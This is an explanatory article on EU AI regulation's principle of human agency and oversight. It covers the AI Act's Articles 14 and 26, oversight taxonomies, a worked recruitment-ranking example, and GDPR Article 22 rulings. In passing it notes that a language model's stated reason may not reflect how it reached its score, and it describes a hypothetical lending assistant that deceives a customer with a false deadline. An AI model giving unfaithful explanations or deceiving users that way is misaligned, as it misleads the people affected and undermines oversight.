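# Human agency and oversight in EU AI regulation: keeping people in control as AI systems change

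## What does the EU mean by human agency and oversight?

Human agency and oversight is a principle of European Union policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Agency means that people can make their own informed decisions when they use an AI system, or when someone else uses one on them. Oversight means that people can understand a system, monitor it while it runs, and override or stop it. An expert group combined the two in ethics guidelines in 2019. EU lawmakers later made part of the principle binding through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, but much of it stayed outside the binding rules. Regulators elsewhere have mostly issued non-binding guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

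### From ethics guidelines to a recital

The European Commission, the EU body that proposes laws, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. According to Smuha (2019) in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission wanted the group to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. The group produced the guidelines first, nine months later. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory lists their four starting ethical principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can get an explanation of what a system does). The guidelines then set out seven requirements that are more concrete, the first of which is human agency and oversight.

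PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes the group as writing that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making". Oversight is one means to that end. A reference entry, *Human Agency and Oversight*, likewise explains that oversight helps keep a system from undermining people's autonomy or doing other damage. The group offered three forms of oversight (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command), and the choice among them was to depend on the application's intended use and potential risks, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *Building trustworthy AI*.

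The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) described AI as a "fast evolving family of technologies", and the proposal contained what a European Parliament summary calls a "single future-proof definition of AI". The proposal's article on human oversight covered only high-risk systems, and the proposal included no general statement of the expert group's principles.

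In an opinion, the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament (2022) proposed a new recital under which AI systems should respect general principles based on the group's seven requirements. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.) The full Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote. One amendment, draft Article 4a, would have put the principles into the operative text for every AI system the Act covered.

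The duty was limited. The text that the European Parliament adopted required operators to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, the first of which was human agency and oversight. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would comply by meeting the detailed requirements that the Act already imposed on them. For other systems, the principles could be applied through other provisions of the Act, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". The strongest requirement applied to public bodies. The Commission and a new AI Office would have had to include the principles in their requests for technical standards, and the standards organisations would have had to treat them as outcomes to aim for.

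*The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023), a commentary on Parliament's draft, objected that the general principles seemed designed to extend the Act's influence beyond high-risk systems. That is a fair description of the article's reach, but a weaker objection to its burden, because a clause ruled out new obligations.

Parliament then had to agree a text with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states and had settled its own position in December 2022. A note by the Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), records four rounds of talks between June and October 2023 and a fifth planned for 6 December. The final Act dropped draft Article 4a but kept its definition, nearly word for word, in Recital 27. Parliament had written that AI systems "shall be developed and used as a tool that serves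 people", and the recital changed "shall be" to "are". It kept the rest of the definition, in which such a tool respects human dignity and personal autonomy and works in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

The recital attributes this definition to the 2019 guidelines and describes their seven principles as "non-binding". Under the recital, developers should apply the principles in the design and use of AI models "when possible", and the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. The recital also encourages industry, academics, civil society and standards bodies to use them in voluntary practices and standards, but it creates no requirements that an authority could enforce.

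For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act turns the principle into a legal duty. Under Recital 7, the rules for these systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. According to Recital 73, people should be able to oversee how a high-risk system functions, ensure that it is used as intended, and see that its effects are addressed over its lifetime. A provider of a spam filter has no equivalent duty under the Act, although the principle as defined in the recitals also covers spam filters.

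(A reader who looks up Article 4a today will find something else. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, reused the number for a rule on bias detection, as the consolidated text at Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, shows.)

### Whose autonomy is at stake

The principle refers to "people" and "humans" without distinguishing their roles. At least three people may be involved, and their interests can differ. For example, when a company uses software to sort job applications, the user is the recruiter who works with the ranking and decides whom to invite. The overseer is a colleague whose task is to watch for faults in the software and stop it if necessary. The affected person is the applicant, whom the software scores. In a small firm, the user and the overseer may well be the same employee, but the applicant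 is always a different person.

The word "user" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, it meant the organisation or person operating the system. In discussions of the 2019 guidelines, it can also mean a person affected by the system. *Human Agency and Oversight* treats user autonomy as central to trustworthy AI, and ties it to people's right not to have a machine alone take decisions that have legal effects "on users" or affect them in a similarly serious way. In the recruitment case, that user is the applicant. Parliament's amendments replaced "user" with "deployer" and separated the roles more clearly by defining "affected person" to include anyone subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it.

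Giving one of these people control does not automatically give it to another. A recruiter who may ignore the ranking keeps her agency, but the applicant benefits only if the recruiter uses that freedom well. An overseer who can switch the software off protects future applicants but does little for someone it has already rejected. The stakes for affected persons can be high. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), lists eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the matters that automated systems now help to decide.

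### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The three forms of oversight in the guidelines have caused much confusion, partly because "the loop" is only a metaphor. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, presents them as different degrees of oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the first two differ in kind and distinguish them by what causes a decision.

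A *human-in-the-loop* is a person whose contribution is needed for the process to produce a decision. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate. They give the example of a judge who receives a computer-generated score for the risk of reoffending, where there is no sentence until the judge decides.

A *human-on-the-loop* has a corrective role outside a process that runs without them by default. They can block, change or override its output. For example, a safety operator might watch a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The robots navigate and pick items by themselves, and the operator steps in when something looks wrong.

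The easiest way to tell whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is to ask what happens if they do nothing. Baum and Laux apply this test to a well-known ten-point scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. These levels are one step apart on the scale, but the human's causal role changes, because at level 6 doing nothing lets the action proceed. The 2019 definition blurs this distinction because it depends on whether a person can intervene in every decision. Someone with an unused veto over each decision would be in the loop by that definition but on the loop by Baum and Laux's.

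*Human-in-command* is a wider term, which the guidelines use to mean authority over the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and the power to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. The head of a benefits office has this role if she lets staff use a fraud-scoring tool to set the order in which they review files, forbids them to stop a payment based on a score, and can withdraw the tool. Baum and Laux have no such category, since their taxonomy covers systems in operation and not the decision against using one.

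Baum and Laux divide corrective control by its timing. A warehouse operator who can stop an action before it takes effect works synchronously. A manager who reads the logs every week works asynchronously and can only improve later decisions. Anticipatory oversight comes before the system acts, when a person sets its limits, its permissions or the conditions under which it must behave differently. This matters for systems such as self-driving cars, because no passenger can correct an emergency braking manoeuvre while it happens, but someone can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes in advance. Baum and Laux count these advance choices as oversight, rather than ordinary engineering design, only if the person can inspect how the system behaves in its particular setting and revise the limits.

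Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An employee who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, is in the loop but does not oversee the system. They conclude that legal oversight always belongs to the corrective role, even when the same person also takes part in the decisions. They worry about this double role because people who help run a process are badly placed to keep a critical distance from it. One remedy they suggest is a second, independent overseer who reviews patterns across many decisions.

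Baum and Laux raise a related problem about judgment. The judge in their example could reach a view of the case without the risk score, but a clinician who has supervised an intensive-care warning system for years may have come to use the system's criteria for deciding which patients are in danger. She could still override the system, but her check on it would be less independent. Baum and Laux offer no data on how often this happens. Their paper proposes concepts and expressly does not set out to interpret the AI Act's terms, and a court could read the Act differently.

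### Risk tiers, roles and product law

How much oversight the AI Act demands depends first on the risk tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026.
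- **High risk.** These systems are lawful under strict conditions. Some are part of a regulated product (Annex I of the Act), such as an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Others serve a listed use (Annex III), such as exam scoring, CV sorting or credit scoring.
- **Limited risk.** The duties here are mainly about transparency. People should know, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot.
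- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and AI in video games fall here, and the Act adds almost nothing to the law that already applies to them.

The binding human oversight duties cover high-risk AI systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed the date from which they apply. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which companies can use to build many different systems.

For high-risk systems, the duties fall mainly on two parties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. The software company that sells the CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. Under Recital 73, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system reaches the market, but the people who carry out the oversight usually work for the deployer.

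The Act's origins help explain this division. The Commission modelled it on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements (the conformity assessment), attaches the CE mark to declare that it meets them, and then answers to market surveillance authorities. The AI Act uses all of these instruments. They suit products whose purpose is known when they leave the factory, and they turn human control partly into a product feature, like a guard on a saw. It is harder to certify before a sale that the person using the system will be alert, trained and free to act.

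EU lawmakers also wanted the Act to last. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, describe its wording as "deliberately abstract", so that it can apply broadly and adapt to change. But they also report that developers, who face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most breaches, want to know more exactly what they must do.

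The EU has two aims that may conflict. It wants human control that people can depend on, which favours precise duties that an authority can check, such as requiring a named person to approve each decision. It also wants rules that will still fit later systems, including ones that take thousands of steps in the time a person needs to read one step. This favours leaving the form of control open.

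## What does the AI Act require human overseers to be able to do?

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand and monitor it, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output, override that output, and step in or stop the system safely. Article 16 makes providers responsible for a system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, including this one. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to suitable people.

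The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, marks amended passages and shows none in that article. The text of Article 26 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* matches the Commission's copy from before the amendment. But neither article applies yet. According to the European Parliament's research service, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

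Recruitment is one of the listed uses. Suppose a software company (the provider) builds a tool on another firm's large language model and sells it to rank job applications. An employer (the deployer) uses the tool on 400 applications for one post. The tool gives each application a score from 0 to 100 with a two-sentence reason, then sorts the applications by score. A recruiter, whom the employer has also made the overseer, then invites ten applicants to interview.

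### Adding a person does not change the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the software company could not avoid these duties by arguing that the recruiter makes every decision. The draft says that only a system's intended purpose decides whether it falls under Annex III, and involving a person does not change that purpose. The Commission requires human oversight for every high-risk system, so oversight can hardly also be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

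One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the case of the 400 applications. A tool compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a "top 5" list, which recruiters can review, override or add to. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision and could, for instance, place women or candidates with disabilities lower. It also classes a background-check tool as high-risk when its risk scores largely determine who advances, even if human review is formally part of the process.

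Human involvement can still matter under Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
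- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgment itself, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. The work people do around the system can help show that its task is procedural or preparatory. A tool that converts all 400 CVs to one file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories without evaluating them, could qualify.

The ranking tool could not use the exemption. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and it does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as preparatory work. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work. Scoring applicants for suitability is profiling in this sense. Splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules would not help,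 because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision. It takes the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The Commission's discussion of the third condition also describes good human review fairly concretely. The review should be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer should weigh the system's result together with the material behind the original assessment. The system should flag a discrepancy and also provide information about it. This describes how a system can avoid being classed as high-risk, not the duty in Article 14, but it would be odd if the Commission expected less of reviewers where the risk is higher.

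All of this could still change, because the draft is not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The final version does not seem to have appeared by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covered the Commission's work on the Act up to 24 November and did not mention one. The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those guidelines matter more for what "effectively overseen" means.

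### What the wording fixes and what it leaves open

Most sentences in Article 14 set a requirement but include words that let its content vary from case to case. The table separates each requirement from those words and adds the main sentence on overseers from Article 26.

| Provision | Fixed command | Words that scale with the case |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1), design | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | "appropriate" interface tools |
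| 14(2), aim | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None, though it stresses risks that remain after other safeguards |
| 14(3), measures | The provider identifies the measures before supplying the system | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use"; "when technically feasible" |
| 14(4), abilities | The system reaches the deployer in a form that enables overseers to do five things | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
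| 14(5), biometric check | Two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | EU or national law may lift the rule in some fields if it finds it "disproportionate" |
| 26(2), people | The deployer assigns oversight to natural persons | "necessary" competence, training, authority and support |

The word "effectively" in the first paragraph probably matters most. An override button that a recruiter has no realistic chance of using would satisfy a checklist, but it probably wouldn't make oversight effective. The paragraph also covers the whole period of use, so a provider cannot rely only on tests before release. For the ranking tool, an appropriate interface would at least show each score next to the original application and highlight the passages used to support the stated reason.

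Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after providers have met their separate duties to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and ensure accuracy and robustness. If the software company finds that its tool marks people down for career breaks, it should therefore correct the tool and not count on recruiters to notice. The paragraph also covers foreseeable misuse. An employer with 400 applications may well be tempted to reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading further, even if the instructions forbid it, and the provider has to plan for that.

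Under the third paragraph, the amount of oversight depends on factors such as the system's autonomy and the stakes. A tool that only ranks job applicants has little autonomy, though the stakes for them are high. If the employer also lets it send rejection emails, it has more autonomy, and the measures should be stricter. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, it could program the tool to hold each rejection until someone has opened the application, or instruct the employer to have a second recruiter reread a sample of low-ranked applications.

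Article 14(3) does not make clear whether a provider must build an oversight measure into the system whenever that is technically feasible. The phrase "when technically feasible" could mean that it must, but "either one or both" suggests that a provider may leave all the measures to the deployer as long as the result is commensurate with the risk. The difference matters because busy staff may not follow an instruction in a manual, while a built-in block still works.

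### The five abilities, applied to 400 applications

*Understanding and monitoring.* The recruiter needs to know the tool's relevant capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides such a tool's work into stages: extracting information from the CVs (parsing), converting it into numerical form, scoring each applicant against the job description, and drawing up a shortlist. A human then makes the final decision.

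They note that parsing is still difficult because people lay out and phrase their CVs differently. Suppose the tool loses the work history of an applicant whose CV has two columns. The applicant gets a score of 31, and the recruiter can't tell from the score that the work history is missing. She can catch the error only if the provider has told her about this weakness and lets her compare the extracted text with the original CV.

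*Awareness of automation bias.* The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on output, especially where a system gives people recommendations for their own decisions, as this one does. This requires only awareness, and a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. A warning on the login screen might meet a minimal reading of the requirement. A more serious provider could hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own view of the application.

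*Interpretation.* The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available interpretation tools and methods. How to do this depends on how the tool produces its scores. Punzi and colleagues describe two methods: the system can measure the similarity between a CV and a job description, or ask a language model for a recommendation. With the first method, a score of 82 measures how similar the two texts are, which is not quite the same as how suitable the candidate is for the job. With the second, the recruiter needs to know whether the model would give the same application 82 again, and whether the difference between 82 and 79 is meaningful. The model's two-sentence reason may not help much, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect what produced the score.

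In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. So the recruiter can move the applicant in 312th place onto the interview list, or set the ranking aside and read the applications herself. Small design choices affect how free she is to do this in practice. If she can accept the tool's shortlist with one click but has to write a justification for each change, she can still override it, but doing so takes more work than accepting it.

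A ranking poses a harder problem. The recruiter will naturally look at the top of the list, where she can see whether the tool has overrated someone. She won't see the people it has wrongly placed near the bottom, so she cannot correct those errors. At five minutes each, reading all 400 applications would take more than 33 hours, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying the tool. Reading the top 20 and a random 20 of the remaining 380 would take about three hours and 20 minutes. That is manageable and would probably reveal a fault that affects many applicants, but it would miss most individual mistakes.

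*Intervening and stopping.* The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The drafters evidently had machines in mind as well as software. For a ranking tool, a safe state could mean that it sends no further messages to applicants, keeps every application intact, and lets the employer continue by hand. Stopping the tool after it has sent 390 rejection emails would be of little use. A stop function is harder to design for AI agents that act in several other systems at once.

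The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities. A provider could therefore argue that a tool which only sorts a list needs no elaborate stop function. The provider would find it harder to justify leaving out the other four abilities, because a wrong score can harm an applicant.

### Two people for a biometric match

Unlike the earlier paragraphs, the fifth prescribes a specific form of oversight. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these people are in the loop, because the deployer may not act without their confirmation.

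The two people must verify the match "separately". If one officer confirms it and a colleague countersigns without looking at the images, only one person has checked it. The rule does not apply to the ranking tool, so one recruiter can lawfully oversee all 400 applications alone.

The requirement for two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are obvious users of this technology, so the strictest rule in Article 14 may not apply to much of its use. The rest of Article 14 still applies to those systems.

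### What the employer must do

The employer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. In the example, the recruiter should know enough about the job to judge an application unaided and enough about the tool to recognise its typical faults. She also needs authority in practice. A formal right to override the ranking gives her little control if her manager expects her to interview the ten highest scorers and asks for an explanation whenever she does not.

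Article 26 contains several further duties that support this one. The employer must:

- use the tool according to its instructions;
- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions, and inform the provider where relevant;
- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
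- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

If the employer has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If there is a serious incident, the employer must notify the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Suspension is a stronger power than the recruiter's override because it takes the tool out of use for every vacancy. Someone senior enough must also order the suspension, and Article 26 leaves the employer to decide who.

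A public employer must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, and of private companies that provide public services, before they first use most Annex III systems. They must describe how they will implement human oversight and notify the authority of the results. Uuk reports that the AI Office's draft template for this assessment is open for comments until 15 January 2027. An ordinary private company would not have to make this assessment if the same 400 people applied to it.

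An employer can also become a provider without planning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the recruiter pastes the 400 applications into a general chatbot instead of using the specialised tool, and the chatbot's supplier has clearly excluded recruitment. The employer may then have to meet all of Article 14's requirements itself. If the supplier markets the chatbot for almost any task without consistently excluding uses such as recruitment, the Commission's draft would treat the chatbot as high-risk from the start and hold its supplier responsible.

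### The gap between the two sets of duties

A provider and a deployer can each do roughly what its own article requires and still leave applicants with little protection. The software company supplies a clear screen, an override button and a sound manual. The employer appoints an experienced recruiter, pays for her training and gives her authority over the shortlist, but allows her only one four-hour afternoon to review 400 applications. At 36 seconds per application, she has time to accept the software's score but rarely to question it.

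Neither article mentions time or caseload. One could argue that time is part of the "necessary support" an employer owes the recruiter, or that oversight at this pace is not effective. But Article 14(1) covers how the provider designs the system, and the provider does not set the recruiter's working hours. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

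Instructions for use are the main legal link between the software company and the employer. Article 26 requires the employer to follow them, so the company could set a binding limit of, say, 80 applications a day for each overseer. A company that sells its tool on the time it saves has little commercial reason to write such a limit. If the instructions only ask overseers to "review results carefully", the employer has little to implement, and an authority would find it hard to check whether the employer had complied.

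Information can also go missing up the supply chain. The software company in the example did not develop the language model and may not know what data went into it or when its behaviour will change. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement under which suppliers give providers the information and technical access they need. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's compliance and software teams, found that providers who build on another firm's model still lack some of the evidence they need. They warn that a deployer may then struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. Their study analyses a simplified recruitment system. It identifies where the gaps arise but does not measure how much worse recruiters perform because of them.

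Information also flows poorly from deployers to providers, who learn about faults in use partly from deployers' reports. A recruiter who never opens low-ranked applications will not find wrongly rejected applicants, so her employer will have no such errors to report to the provider.

### Oversight on paper only

For the ranking tool, paper oversight might consist of an organisation chart that names the recruiter as overseer, a certificate from an online course, and a log in which she approved all 400 results. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often point to an organisational chart to show that they meet Article 26(2), and assume that this is enough. The chart doesn't show whether the person assigned is competent or has the authority and time to disagree with the software.

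An assessment under the AI Act might not show whether an operator can catch a system's errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. For technical robustness it lists several tests, such as stress testing and adversarial attacks, but all seven of its checks for human agency and oversight are controls. An assessor would confirm that an operator can take over and that tamper-evident logs exist, but would not have to plant an error and see whether the operator finds it. The paper does not present its list as exhaustive, so an assessor could add such a test.

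The log alone would not settle the matter either. If the recruiter changed none of the 400 results, she may have approved them without checking, or she may have read a good sample and found the tool was right. To tell which happened, the employer has to know in advance where some of the errors are.

In a guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency proposes doing this with a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds to produce some wrong outputs on purpose (AESIA, 2025). The deployer uses the mode before the system goes live and again in training, and analyses how people respond. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, which the doctor must identify, mark as wrong and correct. For the ranking tool, the provider could place several plainly qualified applicants near the bottom of a test list, and the employer could count how many the recruiter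 picks out.

The agency developed the guide in a pilot scheme with companies and potential regulators. It is not binding, and the version of 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus. Its other practical advice includes the following:

- The system should log both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. The employer could then see how often, and for whom, the recruiter departed from the ranking.
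- Training should end with an evaluation, and overseers need particular attention when a new version of the system or its data arrives.
- The deployer should decide how much autonomy the system has, and the provider should build the mechanisms which that level requires.
- Every system needs a means of immediate deactivation, alongside a continuity plan for restoring the process it supported.

AESIA is also stricter than Article 14 on the form of oversight. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human-in-the-loop, who validates each action even when there are many. It advises against relying on a human-on-the-loop, whom it describes as someone who can reverse an action only afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. Article 14 states no such preference and requires only commensurate measures. For the 400 applications, AESIA's approach would require a person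 to decide on every rejection, which is feasible but would take several working days. However, AESIA acknowledges in its guide that there are often too many actions for a person to approve each one, and it does not explain what a deployer should do when this is true of a high-risk system.

The guide's advice ends with 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers, including a written explanation of the chosen level of autonomy and a manual for interrupting the system. These would help an authority see who was responsible for what, but an employer could compile its share and still give the recruiter only an afternoon. The forced-error mode is better evidence, but AESIA restricts it to test environments because planted errors in live use could harm real people. A recruiter who knows she is being tested may read more carefully than she does in her normal work.

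## How does EU law protect the people an AI system affects?

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the recruiter powers over the ranking tool, but the applicant in 312th place has to rely on other rules. Other parts of the Act forbid some kinds of manipulation and entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions. A 2024 directive gives more protection to people who find work through apps.

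### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans two practices that interfere with a person's ability to decide for themselves. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and they cover any AI system, whatever its risk tier. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
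- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems from exploiting, by any technique, a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims to distort the person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

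Suppose the assistant in a lending app falsely tells a customer that an offer ends in ten minutes, and she takes a loan she cannot repay. That looks like deception under point (a). If the app instead picks out customers who run out of money before payday and pushes its most expensive loan at them, point (b) fits better, even if everything the app tells them is true. Under Recital 29, neither ban requires the lender to have intended harm. The same recital protects ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

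The harm condition limits how far these bans protect autonomy. If a deceptive chatbot talks a shopper into buying a jacket, she has lost some agency but has probably not suffered significant harm. The third condition in point (a) may also be hard to prove, since it depends on what she would have done without the chatbot. Violating the bans carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the money does not go to her. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Article 5 gives her no right to have a decision about her reconsidered.

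### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

A bank that turns down a loan by computer usually tricks nobody. Article 22 of the GDPR deals with this more common kind of case. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had the opportunity to interpret it in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog (2023) noted at the time. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

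1. There is a decision.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

If all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. Article 22 is worded as a "right", but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a bank can break it even if no customer objects.

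The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the body that decides why and how to use the data), decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, if the controller relies on a law instead, that law must provide at least the same rights.

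Human involvement can therefore matter at two points. If someone genuinely takes part before the decision, it is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If nobody does, but an exception allows the decision, someone must review the case afterwards if the affected person asks. This later review is corrective in Baum and Laux's sense, except that the affected person starts it rather than the overseer.

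### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores. It calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman (OQ in the judgment) after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

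If SCHUFA was right about that, Article 22 did not apply to it. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could already be an automated decision.

The CJEU answered yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It considered the three conditions in turn. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The scoring was automated, since everyone accepted that it was profiling. The effect was significant, because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer a loan when the score was low.

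The Court also considered what would happen if the score were instead treated as preparation and the bank's refusal as the decision. The agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain it, but generally could not, because it does not know how the agency calculates the score. Companies could therefore get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

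Producing such a score is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. The German court had identified only one possible basis for an exception, a provision of German data protection law, and doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left the German court to check whether it was.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of the process. The Court considered whether the scoring was automated and did not examine what the bank's staff did with the result. But it set no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that follows the score in almost every case clearly draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether a bank would still do so if its loan officers departed from the score in one case out of five.

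It is also unclear how far this reasoning applies to the 400 job applications. A recruiter who only ever interviews the top ten draws strongly on the ranking. However, the CJEU tied its argument about a gap in protection to a case with three parties, and an employer that runs the tool itself could not claim that another company holds the explanation. A court might instead ask whether the recruiter played a real part in the decision.

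### What an explanation has to contain

The rights to comment on a decision and contest it are of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

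An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the year around the date of her own score, so that she could verify this information.

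The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, even if the system is complex.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years. This would be more useful to most people than a formula. It would also give CK something definite to dispute, such as the date she moved.

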